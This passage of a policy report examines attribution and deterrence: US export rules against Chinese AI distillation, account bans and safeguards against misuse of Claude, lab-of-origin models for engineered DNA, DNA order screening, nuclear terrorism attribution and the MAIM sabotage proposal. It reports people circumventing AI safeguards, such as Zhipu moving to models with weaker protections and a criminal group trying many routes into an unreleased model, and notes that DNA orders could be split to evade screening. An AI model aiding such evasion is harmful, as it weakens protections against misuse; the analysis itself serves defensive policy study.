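The United States could punish the companies without arresting anyone, for example by putting them on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, June 2026) reported that the White House had held back to avoid inflaming tensions with China before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. In July, after a new threat of sanctions, China told Washington to stop politicising technology and trade, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that by mid-October the United States had still not blacklisted any company for distillation.

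The government took its largest step on November 19, when it restricted remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies had been able to get around limits on buying the chips by renting computing power in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because someone could divert them.

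This rule denies Chinese companies the means to build models, but it doesn't punish them for copying. BIS (2026), the export-control bureau at the Commerce Department, presents the rule as closing a way around existing chip controls and doesn't mention distillation. The rule applies to Chinese companies because of where they are headquartered, whether or not they have copied an American model, so it gives them no reason to stop copying. In the terms of Baliga and colleagues' model, attacking doesn't make retaliation more likely.

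The threat of punishment falls on data centres and chip suppliers instead. The United States can't easily put pressure on a laboratory in Beijing, but a data centre in Malaysia that ignores the rule risks losing its supply of American chips. Sanctions on criminals' Bitcoin addresses rely on similar pressure on exchanges.

The rule could slow Chinese developers considerably. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule's effect on distillation is less certain. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that distillation could undercut the chip limits, because developers can copy their American rivals' abilities instead of building their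 own. Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale also takes many advanced chips. Both can be true, because copying a model's abilities takes fewer chips than developing them but still takes some. The shortage could therefore make copying more attractive while limiting how much a company can do with what it copies.

### Where each pursuit stopped

In all three cases a company found the misuse on its own service, so the early steps of the attribution chain were easier than usual.

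| Step | Storm-2139 | 2025 spying campaign | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the harm | Yes, in July 2024 | Yes, in September 2025 | Yes, in one case before the copier had released its model |
| Trace it to a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trace it to an account | Yes, but the accounts belonged to theft victims | Yes | Yes, to thousands of fake accounts |
| Identify who was responsible | Yes, for at least six people | A government, but no named person | Yes, seven companies |
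| Reach them | Possible in Britain and the United States, unlikely in Iran | No sign of it | Possible through trade restrictions |
| Punish them | Loss of a website, but no known arrest or judgment | No announced penalty | No blacklisting for distillation by mid-October 2026 |

The United States has no extradition treaty with Iran, so the Storm-2139 member there is out of reach unless he travels. The members in Illinois, Florida and Britain are within reach of the police, but it isn't publicly known why they haven't been prosecuted. In the spying case, no individual has been publicly identified.

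Attribution went furthest in the distillation cases, where Anthropic identified the companies and, in DeepSeek's case, some of the researchers. The US government could also impose a penalty without an arrest, but by October it had not done so for distillation. Better tracing would not have changed that, because the White House spared DeepSeek in June to protect US relations with China.

### Which measures changed behaviour

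In the cases where Anthropic describes what happened after it banned accounts, the bans interrupted the offenders for days at most. Bans work better when the provider knows who is behind an account. Anthropic now tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against them together rather than one at a time. Attribution can therefore help prevent misuse even if no government punishes the organisation.

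Publicity frightened individuals more than companies. The members of Storm-2139 began to blame one another when they learned of the lawsuit, before Microsoft had named anyone. They were private people who could lose their jobs or face the police. The Chinese government publicly defends DeepSeek and Moonshot, and the companies' customers apparently gave them little reason to stop.

Besides drawing publicity, Microsoft's lawsuit took away a website and gave the company legal means to collect evidence. A similar lawsuit would do less against a foreign intelligence service, which can replace a website easily and won't hand over evidence to an American court.

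Denial was the only measure that visibly made an offender give up, and that offender gave up on only one target. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, but Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results and Zhipu eventually stopped trying. A Russian-speaking criminal group also failed to get into an unreleased Claude model after trying more than a dozen routes, including attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days. Both accounts come from Anthropic, which is describing its own defences and can't report attempts it didn't detect.

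Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Fable's defences worked, but Zhipu could still collect training data on hacking from a competitor's model.

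## Deterring catastrophic attacks: biological, nuclear and AI

A society that can recover from fraud and a good deal of spying might not recover from an engineered pandemic, and no court could impose a penalty to match the harm. A threat of punishment that usually works may therefore not be enough. If ten groups could each carry out such an attack, and fear of punishment independently had a 90% chance of stopping each one, there would still be about a 65% chance that at least one went ahead.

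### The anthrax letters

Weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) reports that 22 people developed anthrax that autumn and five of them died.

The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) describes how investigators ruled out an early suspect, Steven Hatfill. In 2008, after seven years, the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a government microbiologist who worked on anthrax, had sent the letters. Ivins had killed himself that July while the FBI was preparing charges (CIDRAP News, *NRC*, 2011), so no jury heard the evidence. The investigation cost about $100 million.

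Microbial forensics, which uses the biology of a germ to trace its source, narrowed the search. The FBI correctly identified the bacteria as the Ames strain, and the spores were genetically similar to those in a flask in Ivins's laboratory. But the flask was not the immediate source, as someone had grown the bacteria at least once more before mailing them, and their genes couldn't show who. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) therefore says the scientific evidence alone could not settle the origin. The review's chair, Alice Gast, called that evidence consistent with the FBI's conclusions but "not as definitive as stated", according to the Associated Press (2011). The FBI replied that it had also relied on ordinary detective work.

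If the FBI was right, the attacker worked for the government and lived where police could easily arrest him, yet the threat of punishment didn't stop him. We can't infer from one case how many other people the threat did stop, but this one shows how slow attribution can be even when the attacker comes from a small professional community.

### Recognising a laboratory by its designs

Sequencing the anthrax genome to a satisfactory standard would have cost about $500,000 in 2001. Sequencing is now far cheaper, and researchers have tried to use the sequence of engineered DNA to identify the people who made it.

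Genetic engineers make many choices, such as which sequence should switch a gene on and how to join two pieces of DNA, and laboratories develop habits in how they make them. In genetic engineering attribution, researchers train a model on thousands of DNA sequences, each labelled with the laboratory that made it. The model learns which combinations of features are typical of each laboratory. Given a new sequence, it estimates the probability that each laboratory on its list is the source.

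Most of this research uses plasmids, small DNA molecules that engineers use to carry genes and that laboratories share through a repository called Addgene. In *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, Nielsen and Voigt (2018) identified the right laboratory 48% of the time. In *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*, Alley, Turpin and colleagues (2020) trained a model on a larger set of 81,834 plasmids from 3,751 laboratories. They grouped laboratories with fewer than ten plasmids as "unknown", which left 1,314 categories. They also avoided splitting plasmids derived from one another between the training and test sets, so that the model couldn't score well just by recognising a near copy.

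A public competition in 2020 used the same data and received entries from 299 teams. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2022) reports the results and tests a combination of the four prizewinning models.

| Method | Right answer ranked first | Right answer in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Voigt | 48% | 70% |
| Alley and colleagues | 70% | 85% |
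| Competition winner | 82% | 95% |
| Four prizewinners combined | 83% | 95% |

The models can also help to clear innocent laboratories. To be 99% sure of including the right answer, the combined model needed a list of 177 of the 1,314 categories, while the best earlier model needed 898. But for three of the four winning models, the stated confidence differed from the actual accuracy by an average of about 24 percentage points, which matters to an investigator who has to weigh the result against other evidence. Alley and colleagues' less accurate model was off by only 1.6 points after an adjustment.

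Later methods have made the results easier to check and reduced the data needed. Wang, Kille and colleagues (2021), in *PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment*, reached 76% accuracy with a tool that shows which pieces of DNA led to its prediction. Camargo, Soares and Marques (2021), in *Deep metric learning improves lab of origin prediction of genetically engineered plasmids*, put the right laboratory in the top ten 76% of the time with a tenth of the sequences.

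Progress on actual pathogens has been much slower. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025) explains that public databases contain too few engineered pathogens to train a reliable model. The laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs are also missing from Addgene.

### An attacker who isn't on the list

In these tests, the correct laboratory is always on the model's list of possible answers. A real attacker may work in a secret laboratory or a garage, and a model can't identify a laboratory that isn't on its list. If there were a 20% chance that the attacker's laboratory was on the list, even the combined model would identify the right one only about 17% of the time.

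Alley and colleagues tried their model on a new plasmid they had designed largely from the published work of two laboratories. The model gave a 35% probability to "unknown", about 3% to one of the two laboratories and 0.3% to the other. When they examined the plasmid piece by piece, the model linked some pieces to the laboratories that had designed them. In a real case these links could be a useful lead, but they would point first to two innocent laboratories whose work someone had copied.

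If the laboratory is secret, predicting its country may be more realistic than identifying the laboratory itself, because its staff probably share methods with others nearby. A simpler model by Alley and colleagues distinguished American from foreign plasmids 84% of the time, and picked the right foreign country out of 33 about 76% of the time. However, more than half of the plasmids were American, and the model did badly on countries with few examples.

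The method also does not work on germs that nobody engineered, and some engineering leaves no detectable trace. It probably would not have helped with the anthrax letters, because they contained the Ames strain, which was already common in research.

### States and careless laboratories

Supporters believe that better attribution would deter governments from using biological weapons secretly and discourage carelessness in laboratories that might otherwise expect nobody to trace an accident to them. *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* (Lewis, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) adds that it would make governments less likely to retaliate against the wrong country. The paper also notes that attribution doesn't hinder research, and that other governments are unlikely to mistake it for a weapons programme.

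The argument is stronger for careless laboratories. They have reputations, budgets and licences to lose, and they rarely plan to disguise an accident. Britain's 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which Lewis and colleagues attribute to a leaking pipe at a research institute, is an accident for which someone can be held to account. But a model can only identify such laboratories if they contribute their sequences, and a collection of engineered pathogens would be dangerous if stolen.

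Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tested attribution only on scientists who made no attempt to hide. A government with a secret weapons programme has more reason to mislead investigators and more skill at doing so. An attacker could also stage a biological false flag by imitating another laboratory's style. Lewis and colleagues reply that imitation takes effort, restricts the design and still carries some risk of discovery. That argument is reasonable for a government that wants to survive, but weak for a group that intends to claim the attack.

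### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic code usually has to buy DNA. Suppliers can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Unlike attribution after an outbreak, this screening can stop the attack. It also leaves a record of who ordered what, so even a failed attempt gives the police a lead. Screening works on people who have bypassed an AI company's restrictions on biology, or who never used AI.

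AI has made screening harder, because it can design proteins that differ from known toxins but might work the same way. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian et al., 2025) tested screening software on such designs, and the software missed thousands of them. The researchers then helped update it. Donlon, writing for the trade site GlobalSpec, reports that the new versions caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. The designs existed only on computers, so nobody knows how many of the remaining 3% would have worked as proteins. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a harder test with shorter fragments. Two of four updated tools detected the fragments reliably, and upgrades improved the other two.

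A 3% miss rate is less alarming when an attacker takes a risk with each attempt. Each rejected order can alert the supplier, which knows the customer's name and address. Attribution and prevention strengthen each other here, which is unusual, provided that suppliers report suspicious customers and tell one another about them.

Google DeepMind has also developed a watermark for AI-designed proteins, which NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes as a proof of concept. The watermark could reassure a supplier that a design came from a well-guarded AI tool. But an attacker with an open-weight model could leave it out, so a missing watermark would mean little until most honest designers used one.

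Governments have only recently begun to make screening compulsory. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) describes a policy that the United States issued on November 5, 2026. It requires researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that check customers and screen orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers or the many machines already in laboratories, and it requires suppliers to screen only sequences of at least 50 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA). Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that an attacker could exploit the length limit by splitting an order among suppliers. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST, the standards agency that has to enforce the policy, will get enough money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points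 out that extending the requirement to other buyers would take an act of Congress.

Britain published voluntary screening guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep their American customers.

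Screening by only some suppliers protects people better if attackers don't know which suppliers don't screen. If 80% of suppliers screened their orders, an attacker who chose one at random would face an 80% chance of a check, but one who knew which suppliers didn't screen could avoid checks altogether. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, set a goal of more than 80% coverage by 2030. They also want companies and governments to keep it unclear which suppliers are weak.

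### Who gave terrorists the bomb?

Investigators would have far fewer suspects after a nuclear attack, because terrorists would need a weapon, or the material for one, that came from a state. In *The Sham of All Fears*, Lieber and Press (2013) ask whether a government could secretly give terrorists a bomb and escape retaliation. There has never been a nuclear terrorist attack, so they looked at conventional ones. Their data covers more than 18,000 attacks from 1998 to 2008, according to The Wilson Quarterly.

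Investigators attributed about 40% of attacks that killed fewer than five people, but 73% of those that killed at least 100. They attributed 97% (36 of 37) of attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or a major ally. Lieber and Press explain that governments devote enormous resources to the worst attacks and usually solve them through intercepted calls, informers and tips from allies.

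They argue that a sponsor would then be easy to identify. A government would trust a nuclear weapon only to a terrorist group it had worked with for years, and most such groups have one or two sponsors. Of the few countries that sponsored terrorism in 2013, only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. A leader who feared retaliation would therefore gain nothing by using terrorists, and one who didn't could attack directly.

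This makes a strong case that a government would struggle to stay anonymous, but 37 attacks are a small sample. Even if they were typical, the true attribution rate could be as low as 86%. Some groups also claim their attacks, which makes them easier to attribute than secret ones. And the terrorists carried out all 37 attacks, so they themselves were evidently willing to risk identification.

The figures are also a poor guide to biological attacks. The anthrax letters killed too few people to count among the 37, and the FBI took seven years to conclude who had sent them. A bombing is obviously an attack, but investigators may first have to work out whether an outbreak was natural, and they may never agree.

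### Doubtful sponsors, stolen material and suicidal attackers

A government might still gamble that its victim would be too unsure to retaliate. One reader of Lieber and Press's article suggested that Pakistan or Iran could blame rogue officers in its own security services. Press replied that no sane leader would stake his country on his enemies' mercy. This is convincing for a secure leader, but less so for one who expects to lose power anyway. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) describes the prospects for this kind of deterrence as uncertain and recommends that the United States stay vague about how it would respond.

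Theft of nuclear material is probably a greater danger than a state deliberately giving it to terrorists. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) notes that the world had about 1.39 million kilograms of highly enriched uranium, some of it poorly guarded. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, adds that material could also come from a renegade scientist such as A.Q. Khan, whose network sold Pakistani nuclear technology abroad. In either case, the material might be traced to a government that never chose to attack anyone.

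Threats could encourage a negligent government to guard its nuclear material better. The United States has warned since 2006 that it will hold states "fully accountable" if they help terrorists get nuclear weapons. Litwak (2016), in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, discusses whether the warning should also apply to negligent states, and sees a conflict between threatening a government and asking for its cooperation. A country that expects blame for a theft may also be reluctant to report that material is missing, which would deprive others of the chance to recover it.

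Litwak thinks that groups such as al-Qaeda and ISIS can't be deterred from seeking a bomb, but that the states whose help they would need can be. Other people in a terrorist network may also be easier to deter than its bombers. Foreign Policy In Focus quotes Pavel and Kroenig's argument that financiers, logisticians and some leaders value their lives and possessions. Trager and Zagorcheva (2005), in *Deterring Terrorism*, also argue that threats can discourage local militant groups from cooperating with al-Qaeda.

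This kind of indirect deterrence works only if the attacker needs help. A nuclear bomb requires rare material, so most work against nuclear terrorism concentrates on guarding that material. The number of countries with weapons-usable nuclear material fell from 32 in 2010 to 24 by the end of 2015. A lone biologist might need no sponsor and only ordinary supplies, which would leave governments with fewer people to threaten and fewer materials they could guard.

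### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Some researchers want to extend deterrence to the development of AI itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that major powers would sabotage a rival that came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They would fear that the rival might lose control of it or use it to dominate everyone else. If every government expects sabotage, none has much to gain from trying to build superintelligence. The paper calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

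The sabotage could begin with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks, with missile strikes on data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a situation that may soon exist and are not calling for attacks, much as Cold War strategists described nuclear deterrence without recommending nuclear war.

Nuclear retaliation can follow an attack, but sabotage has to happen before a rival's project succeeds, because a country with superintelligence may be able to defeat any retaliation. MAIM therefore combines the threat of a loss with denial, and depends on knowing what a rival is building and how close it is to finishing. A government can see a large data centre from a satellite, but not whether its computers are running a chatbot or training a dangerous new system. A software breakthrough might leave no outward sign.

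Late detection and false alarms would both weaken the threat of sabotage. If governments notice a dangerous project too late, sabotage can't stop it. If they often mistake harmless projects for dangerous ones, a government gains little by giving up a dangerous project, because it might be sabotaged anyway. False alarms have a similar effect in Baliga and colleagues' model of cyberattacks.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest ways to make the arrangement more stable, including inspections and building data centres far from cities. Inspections would reduce mistakes, but a government might refuse to show a rival its most valuable technology, especially if the visit would reveal how to sabotage it.

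*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a different problem. Governments have good reasons to protect their AI projects from spies and hackers, and better surveillance may make covert sabotage harder. If the defences become strong enough, missile strikes will be the only credible threat left, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. A government might keep building because it doubts that its rival would risk a war over a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on AI projects staying vulnerable, but security that keeps criminals from stealing a powerful model also makes it harder for a foreign government to sabotage the model.
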